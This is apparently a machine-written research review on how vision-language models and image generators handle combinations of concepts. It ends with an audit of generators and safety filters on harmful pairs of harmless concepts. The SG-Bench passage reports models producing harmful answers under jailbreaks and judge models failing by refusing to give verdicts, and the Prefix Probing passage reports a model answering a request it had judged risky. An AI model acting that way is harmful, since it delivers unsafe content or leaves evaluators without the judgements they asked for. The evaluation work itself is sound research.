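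*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that a model could pass many such tests without using the picture. The programs that wrote the false captions often produced nonsense, such as olives and grapes "inside a plate", or bad grammar. Two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and another that checks grammar, beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks.

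The SugarCrepe benchmark has 7,512 tests. ChatGPT wrote plausible false captions, people removed any that happened to be true, and the researchers then selected tests so that blind models, which see only the captions, did no better than guessing. Training on hard negatives helped much less on this benchmark than on older ones. On older tests with swapped words, a model trained on swaps scored 94.5%, compared with 68.8% for one given ordinary training on the same photographs. On SugarCrepe's swap tests, the scores were 76.2% and 70.8%, while people scored 99.5%. Among 17 CLIP models without this extra training, the best scored 96.9% when the false caption replaced an object, but none exceeded 67.5% when the caption swapped two objects.

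### Correct paraphrases

Training on hard negatives can also make a model reject true descriptions. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added a hard positive to each test, which is a slightly changed caption that is still true. For the caption "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". A model passes if it scores both true captions higher than the false one.

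On tests that replaced a word or phrase, plain CLIP's score fell from 61.6% to 46.8% when the hard positives were included. The score of DAC-LLM, a version trained on hard negatives and extra captions, fell from 87.6% to 48.9%, so its lead over plain CLIP shrank from 26 points to about 2. People scored 97%, and guessing gives 33%.

This happens because every slightly altered caption in this kind of training is false, so a model can succeed by learning to detect alterations. DAC-LLM scored the true paraphrases slightly lower on average (0.131) than the false captions (0.134). When Kamath and colleagues also trained on hard positives, the model reached 58.0% on the stricter test, which is better than either of the other models but far below human performance.

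A safety classifier could pick up a similar habit if every syringe in its training pictures came from a harmful scene.

### Winoground and its scoring rule

*Winoground* (2022) prevents some of these tricks. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. To get credit for an item, a model must prefer the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Scoring the pairs at random would earn credit one time in six, and people score about 85.5%. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 10.25% for SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, and 69.75% for GPT-4.1, a language model that also reads images.

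The items test more than composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of them required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. On a small subset that depends on pragmatics, people scored only 41%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the scoring rule also understates models' ability. Suppose picture 1 scores 0.31 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, while picture 2 scores 0.27 with its own and 0.26 with the other. Each picture scores higher with its own caption, but caption 2 scores higher with picture 1, so the model fails the item. Their alternative rule adds up the scores for each way of pairing the pictures with the captions, and the model passes if the correct pairing has the highest total. It passes here because $0.31+0.27$ is greater than $0.29+0.26$. Under this rule, SigLIP-B16 reaches 67% and GPT-4.1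 reaches 91.38%.

Random guessing succeeds half the time under the new rule, so SigLIP's improvement is smaller than it looks. The rule also relies on each caption belonging to exactly one picture, but a safety filter has no second picture to compare with. If the filter uses a fixed threshold, a picture that scores high with every caption causes errors.

### What CLIP's embeddings contain

A poor match score could mean that the encoders never recorded which attribute belongs to which object, or that they recorded it but the comparison failed to use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated these possibilities with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the embeddings while CLIP stays fixed.

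Each probe had to name the colour or texture of one object in a scene with two objects, for example the colour of the cube beside a blue cylinder. Each pairing of attribute and object appeared in only one part of the data, so the test pairings were new to the probes, though not necessarily to CLIP. The experiments used three synthetic data sets. Probes on picture embeddings were right 95% to 99% of the time, and probes on caption embeddings 99% to 100%. But when CLIP had to choose between a picture's true caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was right 50% to 58% of the time.

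A toy example shows how both results can be true. Let the first number in each embedding record which concepts are present. The picture encoder records the arrangement in the second number, and the caption encoder records it in the third:

| Scene | Picture | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Orange square, blue triangle | $(1,1,0)$ | $(1,0,1)$ |
| Blue square, orange triangle | $(1,-1,0)$ | $(1,0,-1)$ |

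A probe can easily tell the two pictures apart, or the two captions. But the first picture has a match score of 1 with both captions. The score is calculated by multiplying the picture's numbers by the corresponding numbers in the caption and adding the products. If a linear layer moves the captions' third number into second place, the right caption scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a layer while leaving both encoders unchanged. The layer is a matrix $A$ that changes the match score from $\langle f_{\text{image}},f_{\text{text}}\rangle$ to $\langle f_{\text{image}},Af_{\text{text}}\rangle$. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on one set of coloured shapes and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. NegCLIP scored 75% on the swaps, but it required retraining 151 million parameters, while the layer has only 262,000. Recognition of single objects became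 slightly worse with the layer.

So part of the failure is in the readout, the step that turns embeddings into an answer. In Brady and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the encoder itself may be wrong on unseen combinations. The choice of filter therefore matters, because Stable Diffusion's checker compares pictures with text and could lose the information about arrangement, while a classifier trained on picture embeddings could use it if its training labels depended on arrangement.

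The readout is only part of the explanation. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the attributes present, and probes on these encoders still reached 66% on pictures and 85% on captions. This makes high accuracy on captions less impressive. Accuracy on pictures also fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. A 74% score on swaps still leaves most of the gap to human performance open.

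Other information is harder to find in the embeddings. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings. With a larger version of CLIP, it recovered 82% of captions like "an orange cat" word for word, but only 24% of those like "an orange cat and a brown dog" and 18% of those like "a cat to the left of a dog". It did worse on captions with counts or negation. With an encoder built for this task, it recovered 93% of captions overall, so the length of an embedding doesn't by itself prevent recovery. Word-for-word recovery is a much stricter test than choosing among eight colours, which explains some of the disagreement with the probes. Koishigarina and colleagues also studied only attributes.

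*CORE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same underlying model as an embedding model, which processes the picture and the text separately and compares the results, and as a reranker, which reads both together. In the paper's example, the reranker distinguishes scenes that the embedding model confuses. Training the embedding model to copy the reranker's rankings raised its average score on three benchmarks from 60.9% to 66.6%. Embeddings are still attractive for filters because a system can store them and compare them with little computation.

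### Testing one concept at a time

A model might fail on a full caption because it didn't recognize one of the concepts, or because it lost track of that concept among the others. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, separated these causes for 15 models. They took captions of up to 12 concepts and split each into short statements, such as "There is a sofa in the image". Both versions had false counterparts with the same change, such as "sofa" to "chair". Recognition is accuracy on the short statements. The integration gap is the fraction of that accuracy lost in the full caption:

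$$\Delta=1-\frac{\text{accuracy in full captions}}{\text{accuracy on short statements}}.$$

The table gives results for six of the models. Guessing gives 50% on SugarCrepe and on the short statements.

| Model | How it judges a caption | SugarCrepe (%) | Recognition (%) | Integration gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | Match score | 81.0 | 69.5 | 2.3 |
| NegCLIP | Match score, hard negatives | 85.0 | 72.8 | 3.0 |
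| CE-CLIP | Match score, hard negatives | 87.0 | 72.6 | 3.7 |
| CLIC | Match score, hard negatives and positives | 84.0 | 70.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | Yes or no answer | 91.3 | 86.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes or no answer | 94.7 | 89.8 | 0.2 |

CE-CLIP has the best SugarCrepe score among the versions of CLIP, but it loses more accuracy in full captions than plain CLIP. Its improvement comes from better recognition, as does most of the lead of the models that generate text. Plain CLIP's errors on short statements are far larger than its extra loss in full captions.

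Gandhi and colleagues replaced a concept with one absent from the scene and never swapped two that were present. A model that only lists the concepts in a scene could do well at this, so the small gaps don't mean that the models can recognize how concepts are arranged. Even the short statements contain small combinations, such as "a dark brown sofa", because an attribute or relation can't stand alone in a sentence.

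In a second experiment, the models chose among five captions that differed in one type of concept. Accuracy fell mainly when captions contained more concepts of the type being tested. For example, adding attributes made it harder to choose the caption with the right attributes, while adding objects or relations usually had little effect. Text-generating models lost less accuracy than CLIP-type models when captions contained many objects, but they still lost accuracy when captions contained many attributes.

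### Failures that remain in models that generate text

Models that answer questions about a picture have overcome much of CLIP's difficulty with attributes in simple scenes. On ColorSwap, which swaps the colours of objects, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scores 91.1% and SigLIP-B16 scores 30.3% under the strict scoring rule. Spatial relations and counting remain much harder, at least for small open models.

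In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) tested six of these models on three-choice questions, such as where a person is relative to a car. The three most recent models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, scored 40% to 51% on spatial questions and 39% to 45% on counting. Guessing would score 33% on both. Nobody checked the automatically written questions by hand, so faulty questions may account for some of the errors. Larger commercial models may do considerably better.

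Training on hard negatives also had uneven effects on a separate benchmark of spatial relations. One model improved from 62.8% to 85.9%, while two others gained about three and six points. The improvement barely carried over to judging whether statements about a picture were true, where the largest gain was about three points.

Text-generating models can also rely on wording instead of the picture. *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2023) replaced the pictures in existing benchmarks with random noise. CLIP fell almost to chance, but LLaVA, an early text-generating model, did nearly as well as with the real pictures because it favoured fluent captions. When the right description was a bare list of nouns and adjectives and the alternatives were fluent captions of other pictures, LLaVA chose correctly only 27% of the time. Newer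 models still rely on wording to some extent. In Chodavarapu's tests, each of the six models answered between 66% and 95% of questions about parts and wholes correctly when given a plain grey image. Gandhi and colleagues balanced their captions to remove such clues, so the high scores they report for text-generating models are better evidence that the models use the picture.

Fine-tuning a general model for matching can remove an ability it already had. Song and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.9% on multiple-choice questions about negation, while a reranker based on it scored 26.1%. Further training on their data, which covers several degrees of mismatch, raised the reranker's score to 69.8%. Developers who turn a general model into a guard model could cause a similar loss and not notice it unless they test for it.

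These differences may barely show on ordinary unsafe pictures. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared a question-answering model with two CLIP-based classifiers and found similar accuracy, although the question-answering model was best overall and had its clearest lead on horror. One obvious concept is often enough to identify an ordinary unsafe picture, so a filter can do well on these pictures without connecting concepts.

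## Generation and recognition compared on the same material

Researchers usually test generators and recognition models on different material and score them in different ways, so the difference between their scores means little. A smaller group of studies uses the same material for both tasks, and some also use the same network. Some of these studies find that generation works better and others that recognition does, and much depends on how each study poses the recognition task.

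### The Generative AI Paradox

The first broad comparison was *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023). Its hypothesis is that generative models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, whereas people almost always have to understand such work before they can produce it. Let $g$ be a score for producing answers to a task $t$, and $u$ a score for understanding them. The hypothesis holds for that task if

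$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon.$$

In words, a person who produces answers as well as the model would understand them better, by some sizeable margin $\epsilon$.

The hypothesis compares a model with people, while the generator-classifier gap compares what a model produces with what it recognizes. Suppose a model and a person each produce 80% of answers correctly, but the model recognizes 85% and the person recognizes 97%. With a margin of 10 points, the hypothesis holds because the person's recognition is 12 points higher than the model's. But the model still recognizes more than it produces, so its generator-classifier gap is minus 5 points.

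West and colleagues tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model that had written an answer to a question also had to pick the right answer from a list. In the interrogative test, it answered questions about something a model had generated. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

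The selective test covered 13 language datasets, and crowd workers judged the written answers. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote better answers than people did but was worse at choosing the right answer from a set of options, and on seven of those 10 this was true of both models.

The models did much worse when the wrong options were subtle. In one summarization task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time from easy alternatives but only 19% of the time from hard ones, while people stayed accurate on both. This was the most extreme case, and most of GPT-4's mistakes were on long texts. One weakness of the method is that researchers can make the choice harder without changing the writing task, so the size of the gap between writing and choosing depends partly on how they pick the wrong answers.

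The image tests provide little evidence about how generation compares with recognition, because different models did the two tasks. Midjourney generated the pictures, and CLIP and OpenCLIP did the recognition task. Midjourney's accuracy was lower than theirs. West and colleagues still counted the result as support for their hypothesis, because CLIP and OpenCLIP chose less accurately than people and an average person presumably couldn't draw as well as Midjourney.

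### How a diffusion model becomes a classifier

A diffusion model can do both jobs with the same weights. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned one into a classifier without any further training. Given a picture $x$ and a list of possible captions, the method works as follows:

1. Pick a noise level $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the noise into the picture:
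$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$
The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 when there is little noise and near 0 when there is a lot.
2. For each caption $c$, have the network predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption.
3. Record the squared error of each prediction, $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2$.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and other noise, and choose the caption with the lowest average error.

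The right caption tends to win because it helps the network work out what lies under the noise. The justification is Bayes' rule. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, the best caption is the one that makes the picture most probable, and a low average error approximately means a high probability. Writing $E_i$ for the average error under caption $c_i$, the method estimates

$$p(c_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E_i}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}.$$

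The comparison has to use the same noise for every caption, because the error varies far more with the noise than with the caption. Suppose the right caption gives errors of 0.412 and 0.388 on two samples of noise, and a wrong one gives 0.415 and 0.391. The right caption has the lower error on both samples. But if we tested the right caption only on the first sample and the wrong caption only on the second, the wrong one would have the lower error, 0.391 against 0.412.

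The method is too slow to use as a filter. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on one graphics card to identify the breed of a pet, and about 1,000 seconds to choose among 1,000 categories. The method is more useful as an experiment. A network that had learned the exact probability of every picture given each caption would be an ideal classifier. If a network draws a scene well but can't recognize it, its probabilities must be inaccurate in ways that don't spoil its drawings.

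### Recognizing one's own pictures

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to three versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with five versions of CLIP on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The diffusion classifiers did well on spatial positions but were usually worse than CLIP at recognizing objects and counting. Stable Diffusion 3-m was by far the best of the three at drawing combinations, but it scored 39% as a classifier, against 43% for the older versions.

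The benchmark pictures often look very different from those Stable Diffusion draws, so Jeong and colleagues built a second test, Self-Bench, from the models' own output. Each version of Stable Diffusion drew four pictures for every GenEval prompt, and a picture counted as correct only if all three reviewers approved it. The classifiers then had to match pictures with captions. If a picture showed a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, the wrong captions put it to the right, above or below.

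The better generators were also better at classifying their own pictures, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two accuracies. This is evidence against a general split between drawing and recognizing, but the tasks may explain part of the correlation, since a single object is easier to draw and to recognize than a spatial relation. Some of the scores are also based on very few pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the right spatial relation in only 6 of 400 attempts, compared with 113 for 3-m.

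Accuracy fell when the pictures came from another version. The drop was largest for 3-m, which lost between 33 and 40 points on tasks with colours, spatial relations or two objects. The prompts were the same, so the look of the pictures probably has a large effect on accuracy. 3-m tends to draw centred objects with a glossy finish, unlike the older versions.

The noise levels explain part of the drop. The network hardly uses the caption at low noise because nearly the whole picture is visible. At high noise, almost nothing is visible, so the network draws whatever the caption describes. Only the levels in between help to tell captions apart, and which levels these are depends on the model and task. In one comparison on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, 3-m had zero accuracy at more than half of the noise levels, and an equally weighted average includes all of those levels.

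Jeong and colleagues therefore learned a weight for each noise level from 5% of a benchmark's examples, with another 5% for validation. The score of 3-m rose from 63% to 98% on a test of which attribute belongs to which object, and from 30% to 42% on a spatial test. 3-m then beat the older versions, which gained little from the same weighting. Much of the failure was in how answers were read out of the model, as it was when Koishigarina and colleagues added a linear layer to CLIP. But the weights were learned from labelled examples of the benchmark itself, so a fair comparison would let CLIP learn from those examples too.

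### What sways a diffusion classifier

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (July 2026), Fathi, Ayar and colleagues compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with a version of OpenCLIP that has the same text encoder. Differences in how the captions are encoded therefore can't explain the results, although the two models still differ in other ways.

In one test, models had to identify the colour of a fruit or vegetable pictured beside another. When both items had their natural colours, OpenCLIP gave the other item's colour 87% of the time and the right colour 11% of the time, compared with 64% and 21% for the diffusion classifier. Fathi and colleagues suggest that in a picture of a carrot and an eggplant, the word "carrot" already accounts for the orange, so adding "purple" to the caption helps the network predict the eggplant. When the items had unnatural colours, both models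 were right about 62% of the time.

The diffusion classifier confused the two objects less often in every category of attribute, but it wasn't always more accurate. On materials and textures, it chose the right answer 8% of the time, compared with 26% for OpenCLIP.

When used as a classifier, the image generator was more easily misled by size and background than OpenCLIP. When a caption was wrong about a small object and the largest object was unchanged, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 77% for OpenCLIP. Changing the colour or texture of the background lowered its accuracy by 15 to 19 points, compared with 5 to 7 for OpenCLIP. The method adds up errors over the whole picture, so large areas count for more than small ones. A syringe on a table in a large room might hardly affect the total, even if the same network can draw a syringe well. Fathi and colleagues found similar patterns when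 they repeated some of the tests on Stable Diffusion 3.

### When a model has the structure but can't write it out

Experiments on parsing, or working out a sentence's structure, provide evidence for the opposite gap. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) studied BART, a pretrained language model whose encoder reads a sentence and whose decoder writes the output. They trained it on artificial English sentences and tested it on structures absent from those sentences. For example, phrases such as "on the plate" described only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and only subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned").

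BART did well on new words in familiar structures but badly on new structures. To test whether the encoder caused the failures, Yao and Koller froze it and trained a probe to read the grammar from its internal states. They trained one version of the probe on BART's original training set and another on that set plus 60% of the test sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences with a completely correct grammatical analysis.

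| | Phrase moved to the subject | More nested clauses | More nested phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's written output | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Probe that also trained on test structures | 85 | 80 | 83 |
| Probe with only the original training set | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Yao and Koller conclude that the encoder captures the structure but the decoder can't use it. The second row supports the claim about the encoder, since a probe given random numbers in place of BART's states almost always failed on these structures. But in the last row, a probe trained on the same data as the decoder did no better than the decoder. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder's states contain information about the structure, but not that recognizing the structure generalizes better than generating it.

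When a question called for a simple stretch of the original sentence, T5, a similar model, answered at least 95% correctly on all three kinds of structure. On harder questions, where the answer depended on an ambiguous structure, it scored 16% and 22%. A version of BART that only had to mark where the answer starts and ends, instead of writing it, did worse on the same questions, scoring 6% and 0%.

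Pretraining may have exposed BART to the supposedly new structures. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, avoided this by training a small transformer from scratch. In one test, the model had seen phrases like "in the room" only with direct objects, then had to handle sentences such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". It got 47% right when translating into Japanese and 55% when writing out the meaning in logical notation.

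Kumon and Yanaka then looked for a part of the network that would do better on its own than the whole network did, by learning which parts to switch off. The part they found scored about 91% on both tasks, so the rest of the network had been lowering its accuracy. But the search used examples of the held-out structure, as the successful probe had. When they erased grammatical information from the network's internal states, they found that this part relied on grammar but also on shortcuts that didn't involve grammar. On phrases attached to subjects, the whole network scored almost zero, and the best part scored 57% in translation and 12% in logical notation.

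Because these models fail while describing a sentence they were given, the failure is broadly one of recognition, even though it appears when they write. A guard model that has to describe a scene before judging it could lose information in the same way.

### Models that draw and answer questions

Unified models both draw pictures and answer questions about them. *Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 15 of these models. Each model answered questions about a picture, such as how many objects it showed or where they were. The model then drew its own picture from the first picture's caption, and a separate judge model answered the same questions about the drawing. All 15 models scored higher on recognition than on generation.

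In another part of the benchmark, a model had to find the mismatches between a picture and a caption. The table shows the scores for both parts, out of 100.

| Model | Questions about a given picture | Same questions about its own drawing | Finding mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1.5B | 94.4 | 47.1 | not scored |
| OmniGen2 | 92.3 | 79.0 | 45.0 |
| BAGEL | 96.0 | 82.5 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 88.1 | 65.3 |
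| GPT-5.2 | 98.6 | 86.3 | 69.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro's ten-point lead in recognition over generation may be partly an artefact of judging errors. The judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on this kind of task, so it could have marked a fair number of good drawings as wrong. Such errors can't explain a difference as large as Janus-Pro's.

The last column matters more for safety because in the mismatch task, a model has to find the problem without being told what to look for. A safety classifier has to do much the same, since it isn't given a question such as whether there is white powder next to the syringe. With the questions about a given picture, the model knows what to check. Mismatch scores aren't directly comparable with the others, but BAGEL's fall from 96.0 to 7.2 is hard to explain by scoring alone.

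*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 646 questions that can be answered in words or with a picture. In one example, a picture shows three ducks and two birds, and the model has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. Answers in words were usually better. The model BAGEL got 88% of questions about world knowledge right in words and 59% in pictures.

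The exception was following editing instructions, where three of the eleven unified models did better with pictures than with text. BAGEL carried out 76% of the edits correctly but described only 59% correctly. Safety researchers worry about this kind of gap, where a model can produce a change it can't describe, but it appeared in only a minority of models and on one type of task.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also report that the difference between the two abilities first widens and then narrows as models improve. Their figures fit this pattern only loosely. UniPic2, one of their examples of a weak model with a small difference, has a slightly larger difference than Show-o2, which they place in the middle group.

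The researchers then taught three models false associations, for instance that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. Training a model to give the new answer in words barely changed what it drew, and training it to draw the new object barely changed its answers. The experiments used only about 100 items, but the results suggest that a unified model may not share much knowledge between its two tasks. If so, teaching it to recognize a harmful combination might not stop it from drawing one, and training it not to draw one might not help it recognize one.

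Counting each unified model as separate evidence can also mislead. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which tested more than 30 models on whether drawing helps them reason about pictures, reports that models built on the same base model behave similarly.

### Language models as writers and judges

A language model can also both respond to a harmful request and judge a response to it. Mou, Zhang and Ye tested 13 models on both tasks for *SG-Bench*, using 1,442 harmful requests. The models had to respond to each request directly and also inside jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. For the judging task, they chose between a harmful and a harmless answer, or labelled a single answer safe or unsafe. The table gives failure rates in percent for five of the models.

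| Model | Writer, direct request | Writer, jailbreak | Judge, two answers | Judge, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1 | 7.4 | 66.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 39.6 | 8.2 | 31.7 |

The comparison depends on whether researchers give the writer direct requests or jailbreaks. Every model failed less often as a writer than as a judge when the requests were direct, but five of the 13 failed more often as writers than in either judging task when researchers used jailbreaks.

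*SG-Bench* also scores a model as a writer on whether it avoids producing harmful content, often by refusing, whereas the generator-classifier gap measures how often a generator can produce it. A model that refused everything would get an excellent writer score, whatever it was able to write. The comparison is between two safety behaviours, so a better writer score doesn't mean that generation is ahead of recognition.

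Some models failed as judges partly because they gave no verdict. Llama 2 13B failed on 31.6% of the choices between two answers, and in nearly half of those failures it gave no proper answer, for instance because it refused. GPT-3.5 failed on 20.5%, almost always by choosing the wrong answer. The problem persists in *AfriGuard* (2026), where up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, even though the researchers had explicitly asked the models to act as judges.

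Other models seem to have misunderstood the task. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut Llama 3 8B's failures on single answers from 43.0% to 15.6% and Mistral 7B's from 40.4% to 17.1%, although a few models got slightly worse. Because three examples removed most of these two models' failures, the weakness is unlikely to be structural. Asking these 2024 models to reason first usually made their judgements worse, but this may not be true of later models trained to reason.

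A model can also recognize a risk without acting on it. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a model that judged harmful requests before answering them. In about 5% of cases, it judged the request risky and still gave a harmful answer. A separate check that used the model's own verdict would have helped in these cases.

### Separating the task from the model

Testing a diffusion classifier on Self-Bench gives the cleanest comparison of generation and recognition in one network, because the weights and the look of the pictures stay the same. But that network was trained only to generate. Its recognition failures may come from how the classifier adds up denoising errors, and its successes don't show how well a filter trained on labels would do. Unified models are trained for both roles, but the benchmarks don't control for how much training each role received. Comparing unrelated models such as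 Midjourney and CLIP can reveal a gap in practice but can't explain it.

None of the image studies here can test for a structural gap, because none trained a generator and a classifier on the same data with the same combinations held out. As a simple first test, researchers could train a generator and a similarly sized classifier on the same four combinations of Okawa and colleagues' coloured shapes, then test both on the small blue triangle. They could also run the generator as a diffusion classifier on the same test pictures. If the generator could draw and recognize the triangle but the ordinary classifier missed it, training to generate would be the likely reason. If the generator could draw it but only the ordinary classifier recognized it, the fault would more likely be in the scoring method or the generator's probabilities.

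Classifying shapes is probably too easy to reveal much. The animals and backgrounds from Brady and colleagues would be better, provided researchers also scored a generator's images of the unseen combinations.

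## An audit of image generators and filters on harmful pairs of harmless concepts

The audit by Zhang and colleagues involves judging whether a combination is harmful, which experiments with coloured shapes and animals leave out. They tested 13 image generators, several safety filters and some methods for editing a generator. Their test collection, TwoHamsters, has 51 harmful pairs of harmless concepts and about 20,000 prompts.

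### Building the test

Fourteen of the pairs are hateful, usually because they join a religious or ethnic group with an object from a stereotype. Twelve suggest violence or physical harm, nine involve drugs, gambling or other restricted activities, and eight suggest disasters or public alarm. Five are sexual, and three amount to harassment.

Zhang and colleagues searched existing prompt collections for these pairs and had a language model write more prompts. For each pair, the language model wrote one prompt with both concepts and two with one concept each. It followed a randomly chosen style, such as "cinematic" or "technical blueprint", to vary the wording. A blocklist removed prompts with explicit words for violence or crime, so the harm had to come from combining the two concepts.

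This produced over 100,000 candidates, which the researchers then reduced in four steps:

1. When two prompts for the same pair were nearly identical, they dropped the more generic one.
2. They had FLUX.1, one of the stronger open generators, draw the pair together and each concept alone.
3. They kept a prompt only if CLIP found both concepts in the joint picture about as clearly as in the single ones.
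4. Two reviewers independently checked the harm labels, and a committee settled disagreements.

The third step discards prompts that FLUX.1 can't draw, which affects the results because FLUX.1 is also one of the 13 generators in the audit.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The list of harmful pairs includes a meteor with the Earth, as a source of public alarm, and a playing card with a gambling chip. Many platforms would allow both. Passing a picture of the meteor and the Earth may be consistent with a reasonable policy, but the audit counts it as a miss.

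### The automatic judge

Thirteen generators and 20,000 prompts produce at least 260,000 images, too many for people to label, so Zhang and colleagues trained a judge model to do it. The model uses CLIP's image encoder, which they left unchanged, with three small classifiers on top. Two identify the two concepts, and the third identifies the category of harm.

The concept classifiers are right more than 98% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, the harm classifier was right only about 80% of the time, so the judge relied mainly on the concept classifiers. If it confidently detected both concepts, it looked the pair up in the audit's list. Under that rule, a nurse preparing an injection from a white powder would count as drug use. In the later version, the judge combines the outputs of all three classifiers.

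Three experts checked the judge by rating 1,000 pictures from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). Half the pictures came from TwoHamsters and half from HarmfulCmb, a collection built from 10 harmful themes with 100 combinations each in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The judge had not been trained on any of the HarmfulCmb combinations. Its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters and 0.49 on HarmfulCmb.

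Zhang and colleagues take the second correlation as evidence that the judge learned something that transfers to new combinations. It probably did, but squaring the correlations shows that its scores account for about 69% of the variation in the experts' ratings on familiar pairs and about 24% on new ones. The judge still seems good enough for comparing generators on the 51 pairs. But it is another recognition model that does much worse on new combinations, although the two collections may also differ in other ways.

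### Why newer generators score worse

The audit uses three measures. The unsafe alignment rate (UAR) is the share of pictures that realize the pair. The overall defence rate (MDR) is the share of all pictures that are not violations. The conditional defence rate (CMDR) is the share of non-violations among only those pictures that do realize the pair. A violation requires both concepts and harm, so

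$$\text{MDR}=1-\text{UAR}\times(1-\text{CMDR}).$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest kind of generator in the audit, has a UAR of 48.6%, so for every 1,000 pictures it makes, 486 show both concepts. Its CMDR is 14.7%, so about 71 of those 486 are safe and 415 are violations. The other 585 pictures count as defended, which gives an MDR of 58.5%. But 514 of those 585 count only because the generator failed to draw the pair, and a generator that produced only noise would have a perfect MDR for the same reason.

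FLUX.1 has an MDR of 1.6%, 57 points lower. Changing the two rates one at a time shows where the difference comes from. The middle rows of the table are hypothetical.

| | UAR (%) | CMDR (%) | MDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6 | 14.7 | 58.5 |
| With FLUX.1's realization only | 99.4 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| With FLUX.1's conditional defence only | 48.6 | 0.9 | 51.8 |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

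Raising realization first lowers the MDR by about 43 points, and weakening the defence then lowers it by another 14. In the reverse order, weaker defence accounts for about 7 points and realization for 50. Neither order is more correct. Comparing violations avoids this problem, because their number is the product of two factors. FLUX.1 produces 2.4 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4, since it realizes the pair 2.05 times as often and a realized pair is 1.16 times as likely to be a violation. On any of these calculations, most of the change comes from better composition.

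Better composition may also explain part of what looks like weaker defence. If an old generator puts the syringe at one end of a room and the powder at the other, the picture contains both concepts but hardly suggests drug use. A better generator would put them side by side. So a fall in CMDR doesn't have to mean that developers took less care over safety, and Stable Diffusion 1.4's defence was already weak, with a CMDR of 14.7%.

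The screening biases the comparison in the opposite direction. FLUX.1 had already drawn every prompt successfully once, so its UAR was almost certain to be near 100%, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 was tested on prompts chosen because another model could draw them. The 43-point gap therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how much better FLUX.1 is at combining concepts. A fair rerun would screen the prompts with a generator outside the comparison, or not screen them at all.

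The general pattern doesn't depend on FLUX.1 alone. The earlier version of the paper reports an MDR and a utility score for ten generators, and the two rankings are almost exact opposites (the rank correlation is −0.94). Newer generators don't always have a lower MDR. Janus-Pro, a fairly recent model, had an MDR of 19.0%, compared with 16.6% for the older SDXL, but its utility score was also among the lowest. The generators differ in data and design as well as size, so this is not a controlled test of scale.

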